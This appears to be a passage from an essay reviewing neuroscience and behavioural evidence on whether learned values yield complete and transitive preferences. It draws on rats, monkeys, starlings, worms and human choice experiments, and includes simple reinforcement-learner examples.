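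One fixed number per reward can't explain why a rat would work harder for one reward but choose another. If a rat presses whenever a reward is worth more than the effort, the reward with the higher breakpoint has the higher number, and the rat should choose it. The numbers might change between procedures, for instance if the drug already in the rat's body alters its appetite for more. Regier and Redish instead favour the explanation that deciding whether to pursue one option and deciding which of two to pursue use different processes. They report the same disagreement in people, who may pay more for A than for B and still take B when offered both. Each procedure gives a complete ranking, but when the rankings conflict, neither is obviously the animal's preference.

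### Is there one scale in the brain?

Disagreements like this would be surprising if the brain put every option on one scale and always chose by it. Many neuroscientists think the brain does have such a scale, which they call a common currency. It would represent how good an option is overall, whether food, money or company. Much of the search for it has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just behind the eyes.

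In the standard experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices in varying amounts while researchers record from single neurons. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe three groups of neurons that such recordings have identified in the area:

- Offer value cells: their firing varies with the value of one of the offers.
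- Chosen juice cells: their firing depends on which juice the monkey chooses.
- Chosen value cells: their firing varies with the value of the chosen offer, whichever juice it is.

Between them, these are roughly the inputs and outputs that a circuit for comparing values would need.

Ballesta and colleagues tested whether the comparison takes place there by showing monkeys one offer and then the other, so the monkeys couldn't compare them until the second appeared. A weak electric current (5 to 15 microamps) during the second offer made choices less consistent, but it didn't change how much of one juice the monkeys would accept in place of the other. The same current during the first offer didn't reduce consistency. In earlier experiments, stronger currents had biased the choices, apparently by altering the values of the offers. These results are good evidence that the area helps monkeys choose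 between juices. They are weaker evidence for a common currency, because both options were always juice.

The recordings could instead show how rewards compare with each other. Hayden and Niv cite the original finding by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz in 1999, in which neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward A, and strongly when it was a worse reward C. Such neurons indicate which reward in a pair is better, not what B is worth. Some later recordings found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv judge that in most of them the responses depend on the alternatives. This may be because neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the rewards on offer. The adjustment would matter little if the rest of the brain could correct for it, but we don't know whether it can.

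Brain imaging in people also gives mixed results. McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013), in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found one region where activity patterns tracked value regardless of the type of good, and others nearby where the patterns depended on the type. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* (2026) compared how people's brains respond when they judge the desirability of objects, events and persons with how they respond to food when hungry or full. Some regions looked similar in an exploratory analysis, but the formal tests found no robust shared representation, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

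### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats

If one brain area held the common currency, switching it off should disrupt choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this by inactivating the medial orbitofrontal cortex in six rats. The rats chose between food pellets of different flavours, such as banana and bacon, by touching one of two screens, which displayed symbols for the flavour and number of pellets. By varying the numbers, the researchers found each rat's indifference point, the ratio at which it chose the two flavours equally often.

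This procedure is close to a small-improvement test. As the researchers added pellets to one side, the rats' choices shifted to that side. If the flavours had been incomparable, an extra pellet should have made no difference over a wide range of offers.

The researchers also compared indifference points across days. If IP(A:B) is the number of B pellets that a rat treats as equal to one A pellet, a consistent rat should satisfy

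IP(A:C) ≈ IP(A:B) × IP(B:C)

If one banana pellet is worth two bacon pellets and one bacon pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, then one banana pellet should be worth three grain pellets. Gardner and colleagues call this transitivity, but it is stricter than the usual condition, which concerns only the order of the flavours. The exchange rates must also agree, as they would if the rat valued all three flavours on one scale. The rats' choices generally came close to meeting this stricter condition.

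Gardner and colleagues then used light to silence the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex on half of the trials. The average indifference point stayed at about 1.65, choices were no more variable, and the equation held as well as it had without the light.

To check that the silencing worked, the researchers gave four of the rats a task in which each pellet required more presses than the last. With the area silenced, the rats gave up earlier in seven of eight comparisons, although they ate just as much when the food was free. The treatment therefore reduced how hard the rats would work for food without affecting how they chose between foods. This fits with the behavior of the rats that worked for the drug but chose saccharin, and makes it less likely that a single number underlies both effort and choice.

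The same team had earlier silenced the lateral part of the area. This also had no effect on choice, but it stopped rats from adjusting their response to a food cue after the food had lost its value. So a brain area can be needed to update values without being needed to choose consistently between familiar foods.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite. Rats chose between drops of blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. Individual rats had modest preferences for one flavour, which changed little when the researchers retested them about four months later. When the researchers silenced the ventrolateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats became less likely to take the larger reward, and their flavour preferences no longer resembled their usual ones. When offered only one reward at a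 time, they still responded faster to cues for larger rewards, so they hadn't forgotten what the cues meant.

The change in flavour preferences may partly be a measurement problem. If a rat responds less to the amounts on offer, its indifference point is harder to estimate, and noise can easily hide a modest preference. But the reduced sensitivity to amount does conflict with Gardner's result. The two teams silenced different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and used different tasks. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits can each support choice when the options are familiar, and that the orbitofrontal cortex matters more when the options are new or changing.

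There is plenty of evidence that several brain circuits carry value signals. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that researchers have found value-related firing in many areas, including the visual cortex. They add that either something makes all these signals rank options in the same order, or the brain needs a way to act when they conflict.

Studies of brain damage also provide evidence against a single store of value. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews experiments in which animals with orbitofrontal damage could still learn which objects led to food, and remembered what they had learned before. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who worked on the monkey recordings, replies that values in economic choice and values in learning theory have in principle "nothing to do with one another". His monkeys had finished learning by the time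 they chose. The theory that the orbitofrontal cortex holds economic values may survive this evidence, but only if those values are separate from learned ones. If he is right, finding economic values in the brain wouldn't show that learned values are preferences.

### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain doesn't normally choose by assigning each option a value on a common scale, which goes further than doubting where in the brain such values are located. They accept that people can work out these values when they need to, but think it's rare. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if they're thirsty or the car if they have to get somewhere, without assigning a value to either.

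Part of their argument is that researchers infer an option's value from choices, so anything else that influences choice, such as attention or a habit of pressing the same button, will correlate with value. A neuron that appears to represent value may instead be responding to one of these influences. It's also hard to say what would count as a value that differed from the animal's choices, since researchers use those choices to measure value.

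People can choose between options without giving each one a value. A flat-hunter can compare two flats on rent, then on location if the rents are close, without working out how good either flat is overall. In laboratory studies, people tend to look up information this way, checking one attribute at a time across all the options. Learning from reward doesn't require a value for each action either, since some algorithms store only tendencies to act.

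Sripada (2026) defends the common currency and replies to the arguments about what choice requires. He bases his positive case partly on imaging studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of money, food, attractive faces and other goods, and predicts the rates at which people exchange them. He also endorses the argument that a single scale is more efficient, because a brain would have to store 4,950 exchange rates to cover every pair of 100 goods, but only 100 values on one scale.

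Sripada answers the learning argument with his distinction between values used in learning and values used in deciding. He says these algorithms need a common currency only while they learn. To adjust the tendencies, the algorithm has to compare the total reward from different courses of action, and that total combines rewards of every kind. I think this is correct about the algorithms, but it doesn't establish completeness. In the juice example, the reward signal distinguished 1 drop from 2 throughout training, yet the trained agent doesn't rank them. An agent that no longer has access to the reward scale can't use it to compare options it was never trained to choose between.

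A similar problem affects Sripada's answer about conflict between systems. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system favors B without assigning it a value. Sripada suggests that the brain compares the systems instead of the options, weighing how accurate, fast and effortful each has been, and follows the better one. There is decent evidence for this kind of arbitration. For example, people plan more when accuracy earns them more, but only if planning improves accuracy. But choosing which system to follow isn't the same as ranking A against B. If a person takes A when she has time to think and B when she is in a hurry, arbitration explains both choices without showing which option she prefers.

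Sripada concedes that people who use shortcuts such as the flat-hunter's don't choose directly by overall value. He argues that they choose which shortcut to use by its value, having learned which ones work well in which situations. He also thinks the common currency claim could hold in some areas of psychology and fail in others, which seems right given how much the evidence varies. But if it fails in some areas, it can't guarantee that every pair of options is comparable.

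### Comparable for a purpose

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any general scale for comparing options. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they hold that two options are comparable only with respect to some "covering value", which might be a goal, a motive or a bodily state. For example, chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights.

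Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and an average teaching score of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university should hire A if only research matters and B if only teaching matters. If both matter, Walasek and Brown think there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, because there is no further quantity, such as academic quality, to which both contribute.

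Two attributes can still trade off when they serve the same purpose. Being outgoing and being conscientious may both make someone a better teacher, so a lot of one can make up for a little less of the other.

On this view, many apparent inconsistencies are harmless. Someone who takes sorbet when thirsty and chips when hungry hasn't contradicted herself, because she is comparing them for different purposes. The *Reward Bases* model, which stores separate values for food and water and weights them by hunger and thirst, can produce the same reversal. The two accounts disagree about cases in which both purposes matter at once. When the animal is both hungry and thirsty, the model adds the weighted values together, whereas Walasek and Brown think that different covering values can't be summed in this way.

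One objection is that people often settle such cases easily. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the chance of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would presumably accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh the danger of the infection against the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown reply that she could make the same choice by following a simple rule, such as putting her own survival first, without weighing the risk of miscarriage.

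That reply works for one choice, but if the rule is to put survival first, she should also accept a treatment that raised the chance of miscarriage by 0.3. If she would accept that risk only for a more dangerous infection, the rule must be more complicated, and it starts to look like a trade-off. Walasek and Brown could add thresholds, but with enough of them the rule would be hard to distinguish from a scale.

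### What would separate the accounts

Walasek and Brown propose a thought experiment. When people choose between two smartphones, adding a third often changes which of the first two they favour, and a fixed exchange rate between battery life and other features doesn't explain this. Walasek and Brown expect the effect to vanish if the experimenter tells people to care most about battery life. It might well vanish, but a common currency predicts much the same, because the instruction would make people give battery life more weight. Sripada's explanation for effects of this type is that a third option resembling one of the first two takes choices mostly from that one, because it wins some of the comparisons that the similar option would otherwise have won.

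A better experiment would give the chooser two purposes and vary how well each option serves them. For example, researchers could tell a hiring committee that research and teaching both matter, then find the research advantage at which it switches from the better teacher to the better researcher. If the committee weighs both on one scale, the switching point should rise steadily as the gap in teaching grows. If it checks research first and considers teaching only when the research records are close, the switching point should stay the same. There may also be a wide middle range where small improvements to either candidate don't change the choice. That would suggest that the candidates are comparable only when one is much better overall, which seems to me the most likely result for hard choices like this one.

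Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether values in the brain add up. Researchers can already tell from orbitofrontal activity which of several amounts of juice a monkey has been offered. If that activity represents value, a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers should produce a pattern like that of a single 0.10 ml offer. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried this. A match would rule out the possibility that the neurons merely identify familiar pictures, but neurons that represented the total volume of juice would also produce one. A test for a common currency should combine different goods, such as juice and a chance to rest, and compare the resulting activity with that for a single good the monkey finds equally attractive.

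The rat experiments suggest a behavioural version of the test that doesn't depend on finding the right neurons. Gardner's equation held for flavours of pellet, which all satisfy hunger. Researchers could apply it to less similar goods, such as food, water and the company of another rat, keeping the animals moderately hungry and thirsty throughout. They could also compare the rats' exchange rates when choosing with their rates when working. If the rates multiplied as the equation predicts and the two measures agreed, researchers could reasonably treat the rats' preferences over these goods as complete, whether or not any single brain area holds the scale. If the rates were consistent for foods but not between food and company, a learned value might stand in for a preference only among foods.

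## Transitivity: whether learned values can produce cycles of choice

An agent that stores one fixed number for each option and always takes the option with the higher number cannot choose in a circle. Tversky (1969) noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that this is true of any model that gives each option its own value, however it arrives at that value. But some people and animals choose in circles. Their numbers may change between choices, they may keep several numbers for the same option, or they may choose in some other way. An apparent cycle can also arise by chance, because hardly anyone makes the same choice every time.

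### Transitivity when choices vary

Researchers deal with this variation by restating transitivity as a condition on how often someone picks each option. Suppose an animal takes A over B on 70% of trials and B over C on 80%. There are three common standards for its choices between A and C:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: it takes A on at least 80% of trials, the higher of the two figures.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: it takes A on at least 70%, the lower of the two.
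- Weak stochastic transitivity: it takes A on at least 50%.

If it takes A less than half the time, its majority choices form a cycle.

A value learner with some randomness in its choices usually meets the strong condition. A common rule sets the chance of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[V(A) − V(B)]/T))

where T controls how random the choices are. With values of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and T at 1, the learner takes A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. The last figure is the highest because the gap in value is widest. An animal that falls short of the strong condition may still have a ranking, since some pairs are harder to compare than others.

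Even this learner produces cycles by chance. If an experimenter offers it each pair once, the three choices form a cycle about 13% of the time. Setting T to 0.5 cuts this to about 3% without changing the values. The number of cycles in a small set of choices therefore partly reflects how random the choices are.

### Cycles that come from pooling

Repeating the choices many times gets rid of accidental cycles but can create others if the choices come from different people. If three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is transitive. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can arise wherever researchers combine many people's comparisons, including those used to train AI systems.

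Pooling one person's choices can also produce a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. A reinforcement learner that is still learning could produce the same pattern if its values ranked the options differently in each of three weeks and someone pooled the choices.

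Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the most the test allows. A second adviser takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. She has no majority cycle, but she fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1. If she ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, she must do both on at least 80%. Transitivity requires her to take A over C on all of those occasions, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce a figure as low as 70%.

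### How a value learner can cycle

A learner with settled values can still choose in cycles if it stores more than one value for the same option, like the agent that valued juice differently in two rooms. The set of available options can be part of the state, just as the room can. The agent then stores one value for lever A when the alternative is B and another when the alternative is C.

Suppose each of three levers pays 1 on half of its pulls, whichever lever is beside it. The agent tries both levers ten times in each pairing and stores the averages:

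| Levers on offer | Stored values | Lever it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A |
| B and C | B 0.7, C 0.4 | B |
| A and C | A 0.3, C 0.6 | C |

Each row puts its two levers in order, but no single ranking of all three levers fits every row. Such a cycle can easily arise by chance. If the levers are equally good and the agent learns each pairing separately, which lever comes out ahead in each row is effectively a coin toss, ignoring ties. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so about a quarter of such agents will have one.

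More experience doesn't necessarily remove the cycle, because an agent that always takes the lever with the higher value never pulls A in the third row again. A stays at 0.3 there while C drifts towards its true average of 0.5. If the agent had kept one entry per lever, it would have combined its 20 pulls of each and got 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.5 for C. The levers are equal, so that ranking is just as unfounded, but it can't contain a cycle.

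There is a simple check for whether single numbers could lie behind a set of comparisons. With one value per option, the differences around the loop must cancel:

[V(A) − V(B)] + [V(B) − V(C)] + [V(C) − V(A)] = 0

In the table they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a more general function v(x, y) for how strongly someone prefers x to y. A ranking by single values is the special case in which v(x, y) is always x's value minus y's. Otherwise v can be positive at every step of a loop.

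A menu-dependent table can also produce cycles of choice even when its values are perfectly accurate. Suppose an experimenter sets the levers so that A gives a reward only when B is beside it, B only when C is, and C only when A is. An agent that learned this would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and would collect the most reward available.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Tversky's explanation of human cycles involves no overall value for an option. His rule resembles the flat-hunter's, who compares rents first and considers location only when the rents are close. In one of his examples, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQs differ by more than 3 points, she takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced. Suppose she has three candidates:

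| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

She chooses X over Y and Y over Z for their greater experience, because the IQ gap is only 3 points each time. The gap between X and Z is 6 points, so she chooses Z, who has the higher IQ.

Tversky designed five gambles to test whether people used a rule of this kind. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A spinner showed the chance as a black sector with no number, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, and the higher chance of winning when they were far apart.

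He kept the eight of 18 Harvard students whose choices in a first session fitted this pattern. They chose 20 times between each pair of gambles over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight had majority cycles. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One of them described the rule accurately, and when asked whether it might lead to cycles, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

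People's choices can form cycles even when they ignore no information. Tversky also considered someone who works out one option's advantage over another on each attribute and adds these up. He proved that with three or more attributes, transitivity is guaranteed only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size on that person's own scale. The procedure then gives the same answer as adding up each option's value and comparing the totals. If small differences count for less than their share, cycles are possible. For example, a car buyer starts with a $2,089 model and agrees to one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. At $2,593, he decides he would rather have the basic car.

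### Were the cycles real?

Regenwetter and his co-authors doubted that Tversky's students had cyclical preferences, because a person whose ranking varies from one occasion to the next can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each more often than not. They tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, a condition that choices based on varying transitive rankings must satisfy. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one student's violation was statistically significant.

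They then ran their own version with 18 students they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles, one of them modelled on Tversky's. The only significant violations of the inequality came from one student, in two of the sets. Two violations in 54 tests is about what a 5% error rate would produce by chance. The test also detected most violations in simulations, rejecting about 77% of patterns drawn at random from those that break the inequality.

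But passing the test doesn't show that someone has a ranking. The test allows a person's ranking to change between any two trials, for any reason, so someone can choose in cycles fairly often and still pass. The adviser had a reason to change her ranking every other day, but it's less clear why a student's ranking of five gambles should change from minute to minute in just the way that Tversky's rule predicts.

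Later work mostly supports Tversky. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fitted models of attribute-by-attribute comparison to Tversky's data. A model that predicts majority cycles had the most support for six of his eight students, though the support was weak for one. For three of the six, the best model also broke the triangle inequality. Earlier analyses of the replications they review had found strong evidence against the inequality for about a quarter of participants.

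Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors used response times to separate real cycles from those caused by noise. People tend to be slow and inconsistent when two options are close in value, so a cycle caused by noise should usually include at least one slow choice. In a rough first check on two existing datasets, 54% of the majority cycles in one and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. Using a formal method that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, they also found cycles in both datasets that no transitive ranking plus noise could explain. Typically, people accepted a series of small trade-offs one at a time but rejected them when combined.

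Some people do choose in cycles, but it takes carefully spaced options to show this. In a single-session comparison with 36 other students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for a cycle on his original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight when he made the steps in the prize smaller. He thought that such rules could be good approximations in ordinary life, where nobody arranges the options to exploit them. His participants also saw the chances and prizes displayed, so the results are better evidence of how people compare described options than of values learned from reward.

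### Starlings and marmosets

Animals have to learn about the options by trying them, so their choices test learned values more directly. The rats that chose between flavours of food pellet came close to satisfying a stricter condition than transitivity. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, trained eight starlings to peck coloured keys for food. One colour always brought four pellets. Another brought two pellets on two-thirds of trials and eight on the rest, and the third brought one or ten in the same proportions. All three averaged four pellets but differed in how much the number varied.

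She tested each pair of colours separately, with about 90 choices per bird. As a group, the birds ranked the moderately variable option first, the fixed one second and the most variable one last, with no cycle. But only eight of the 24 comparisons by individual birds differed significantly from chance. Testing a bird for a cycle requires clear preferences on all three pairs, and only one starling had them. Its choices were transitive.

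When Bateson offered all three colours at once, the birds preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly than when she offered only those two. The order of preference stayed the same, but one would expect its strength to stay the same too if each colour had a fixed value and the extra colour drew choices from the others in proportion.

In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, Yamada (2017) offered six marmosets every pair of five foods. Each monkey chose twice from each pair in each of three conditions: sated, hungry and in between. On average, 15.8% of sets of three choices formed a cycle when the monkeys were sated, 15.4% in the middle condition and 5.4% when they were hungry. Choosing at random would give 25%.

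Hunger seems to have made the monkeys choose more carefully without changing what they liked. The five foods' scores didn't differ significantly between conditions, and hungry monkeys took the food with the higher score more reliably. Similarly, when the learner with values of 3, 2 and 1 becomes less random, its accidental cycles fall from 13% to 3%. The sated monkeys' cycles could therefore have arisen without a cyclical preference. But each monkey made only 20 choices in each condition, so some rankings may have shifted unnoticed. The correlations between food scores in different conditions were only moderate, from 0.40 to 0.53.

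### A cycle in a worm

The clearest cycle of choice in animals comes from *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different chemical on either side, and counted how many went each way. They tested 378 pairs, made from various doses of seven attractive substances and a neutral buffer. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own.

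The 378 pairs give 3,276 possible sets of three, but most comparisons were too noisy to classify. Among 243 sets that were clear enough and contained three different kinds of option, 3% were full cycles. In one cycle, which the researchers reproduced many times, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

Since each result combines many worms, this could have been another pooling effect, with different worms having different rankings. To check this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole rather than diacetyl. Most went to diacetyl the second time, so as a group they had no fixed preference for trimethylthiazole.

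This happened because one smell changes the response to the other. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air, worms that normally approach trimethylthiazole moved away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. The researchers traced much of this to a single pair of sensory neurons that responds to both substances. Mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor kept approaching trimethylthiazole even when diacetyl was present.

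These responses are innate, so the experiment is evidence about how animals choose, not about what they learn from reward. But the worm's cycle has the same structure as the menu-dependent table. The attraction of trimethylthiazole depends on what else is on offer, so a single number can't represent it.

### A decoy and a hungry starling

The options on offer can affect a learning animal's choices indirectly, by changing how well fed it is. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) studied this in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* using decoys, which are inferior options added to see whether they change the choice between two better ones. If each option had a fixed value, a decoy should not affect that choice.

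Starlings chose between a large, slow reward and a small, quick one. The researchers then added one of two decoys:

| Option | Units of food | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 seconds |
| Small reward | 2 | 4 seconds |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 seconds |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds |

Both main options deliver 0.5 units of food per second of delay, and both decoys deliver 0.25. But a fixed gap of 60 seconds followed every trial, so how much a bird ate over a session depended mainly on the amount per trial and little on the delay. A bird trained with the large decoy got five units from each decoy trial, while a bird trained with the small decoy got one and was presumably hungrier by the time it chose.

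In the first experiment, ten birds chose between the two main options without decoys, while a dispenser gave them as much free food as they would have got from one decoy or the other. They favoured the large reward more strongly when they had received less free food, so hunger alone could shift their choices.

In the next experiment, 12 birds trained with the decoys, half of them without correction for how much they ate. In this group the preference for the large reward tended to be stronger with the small decoy, as before, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The birds also appeared to break two standard rules of consistency. Adding a third option to the original two significantly increased the share of choices that went to the small reward, and it also changed the ratio between the two main options.

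The other six birds got extra food that equalised their intake. Their choices between the two main options no longer depended on the decoy (p = 0.68) and violated neither rule.

Within a single condition, a bird's intake was the same whether or not the decoy was available on a given trial, and the decoy's presence made no significant difference to the birds' choices in either group. This is the best evidence against a direct effect of the decoy. With six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and some of the positive results only just reached significance. But the results as a whole fit an explanation based on hunger much better than one in which birds revalue their options whenever a decoy appears.

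Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger might also explain some earlier results. In one study, grey jays that had previously chosen between two poor options took more risks for a large reward than jays used to better options. Before the test, the first group had collected about 25 raisins each and the second about 62, so the first group may have needed the food more. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains all inconsistency in animals.

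### Counting hunger as part of the option

In an example from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, a diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. No one would call her inconsistent, because her hunger changes between choices. Lamb for a hungry person and lamb for a full one can be treated as different options. The objection is that anyone can explain away any cycle like this. If a starling's hunger belongs in the description of its food, then perhaps a gambler's passing mood belongs in the description of the gamble.

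In the decoy experiment, the researchers tested whether hunger explained the shift in choices. They first changed hunger without a decoy, and the choices shifted. They then held hunger constant with a decoy, and the shift disappeared. Either test could have proved the explanation wrong, whereas a change of taste inferred only from the cycle makes no testable prediction. Tversky worried about this, because an observer could always say that the car buyer had changed his mind about the accessories.

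The worm is a harder case. Diacetyl in the air does change how the worm responds to trimethylthiazole, as the researchers showed by varying it separately. That is a reason to count trimethylthiazole with diacetyl nearby as a different option. But diacetyl is nearby because it is the alternative, and if the description of an option includes whatever is offered alongside it, transitivity no longer rules anything out. "A when B is the alternative" can only appear in a choice against B, and transitivity applies only when the same option appears in at least two comparisons. The six entries in the lever table would then count as six different options, and the cycle would disappear without any change in the agent's behaviour.

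However, a complete ban on mentioning the menu when describing an option would be too strict. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe someone who takes an apple from a basket with equal numbers of apples and mangoes, but takes a mango when there are many mangoes and only one apple, because taking the last apple would be impolite. What taking an apple amounts to therefore depends on what else is in the basket.

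For a reinforcement learner, we can reasonably decide whether the menu belongs in the description of an option by checking the rewards. In the rigged version of the lever example, A gives a reward only when B is beside it, so the menu changes what the agent gets and belongs in the description. In the original version, A's rewards don't depend on the pairing, and the agent's entries for it differ only through luck. The agent has learned two values for one thing, and the cycle is a mistake about reward that a few more pulls of the neglected levers would probably correct. This test is less conclusive for people and worms, because nobody can look up what counts as reward for them.

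## Values that depend on where they were learned

An agent that stores one number for each option can't make cyclic choices, but its numbers may depend on which options appeared together during learning. If A always appeared with a worse option and C with a better one, the agent may store a higher number for A even though C gives more reward. In this context-dependent valuation, the agent stores an option's value relative to the alternatives or conditions present when it learned about the option.

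An agent that knows only that A beats B will still correctly choose A in the original setting, so the problem doesn't show there. Researchers look for it with a transfer test. A person or animal first learns about options in fixed groups, such as A with B and C with D. The researchers then offer options from different groups together for the first time, such as A with C. As in the devaluation experiments, they usually withhold the outcomes during the test or look only at the first choice or two. The most useful pairs are options with identical payoffs that were learned alongside different alternatives. A learner who had stored absolute values would have no preference between them.

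### Starlings and equal delays

Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010), in *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, ran a test of this kind with starlings. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, describe the design. Pecking a key brought food after a fixed delay. In one context the birds met key A (5 seconds) or key B (10 seconds), and in the other they met key C (10 seconds) or key D (20 seconds). The keys appeared one at a time, so the birds made no choices between them during training. They then chose between keys from different contexts:

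| Choice | Place in original context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B (10 s) or C (10 s) | B slower, C faster | Preferred C |
| A (5 s) or C (10 s) | Both faster | Preferred A |
| B (10 s) or C (14 s) | B slower, C faster | No preference |

For the third test, the researchers trained the birds with C at 14 seconds and D at 28. The birds preferred B to C when they had met both keys in a single context, so they could tell the two delays apart. But after separate training, C's better position in its own context was enough to offset a delay 40% longer than B's.

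In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) tested whether the birds' preference came from misremembering the delays. They repeated the experiment with seven starlings, which chose C over B 69.7% of the time when both keys delivered food after 10 seconds. On some trials, the researchers left a key lit for 60 seconds and gave no food. A trained starling pecks fastest around the time it expects food, so its pecking reveals the delay it remembers. The pecking patterns for B and C did not differ significantly, so the birds apparently expected the same wait from both keys even though they preferred C.

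Vasconcelos and colleagues adjusted the gaps between trials to keep the rate of feeding equal in the two contexts. This guards against another possible explanation, hunger, which accounted for the decoy effects that Schuck-Paim and colleagues found. But hunger during learning can itself have a lasting effect. In another experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings learned about one key while hungry and another after a meal. They later preferred the key they had learned about while hungry, regardless of how hungry they were when choosing.

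On the dispositional account, the starlings preferred C to B. It is harder to say what they preferred about it, because they expected the same food after the same wait from both keys. Pompilio and Kacelnik answer that the birds remembered how much benefit they had experienced from each key, and that this benefit depended on the circumstances, since C had been a favourable option in its context and B an unfavourable one in its own.

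The birds may have chosen without comparing the keys. They pecked C sooner than B when each appeared alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated choices by drawing one response time for each key from these solo trials and letting the faster response win. In the simulation, C beat B 70.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the birds chose C over B. The simulation was less accurate for A against C, where C won 37.9% of the time but the birds chose it only 19.8% of the time. If choices work roughly like this, each bird had learned how eagerly to respond to each key separately, and its preference depended on which response came first.

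### Why a relative value can be useful

A wild starling mostly finds possible prey one at a time and has to decide whether to dig or walk on. The right decision depends on what else is nearby. Freidin and Kacelnik (2011), in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, reproduced this problem with four keys that each delivered two pellets, after 3, 8, 13 or 35 seconds. The 3- and 8-second keys appeared in one context, and the 13- and 35-second keys in the other. The birds could reject a key and go on to the next trial after a search time that averaged two seconds.

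Suppose a bird in the richer context takes only the 3-second key, which makes up half of the keys it finds. For each key it meets, it collects one pellet on average and spends 2 seconds searching and 1.5 seconds waiting, or about 0.29 pellets per second. The 8-second key brings only 2/8 = 0.25 pellets per second of waiting, so the bird does better to reject it. In the poorer context, taking only the 13-second key yields about 0.12 pellets per second overall. That key brings 2/13, or about 0.15, pellets per second of waiting, so the bird should accept it. A bird that treats the 8-second key as bad and the 13-second key as good is therefore right in both contexts and goes wrong only when the two keys appear together.

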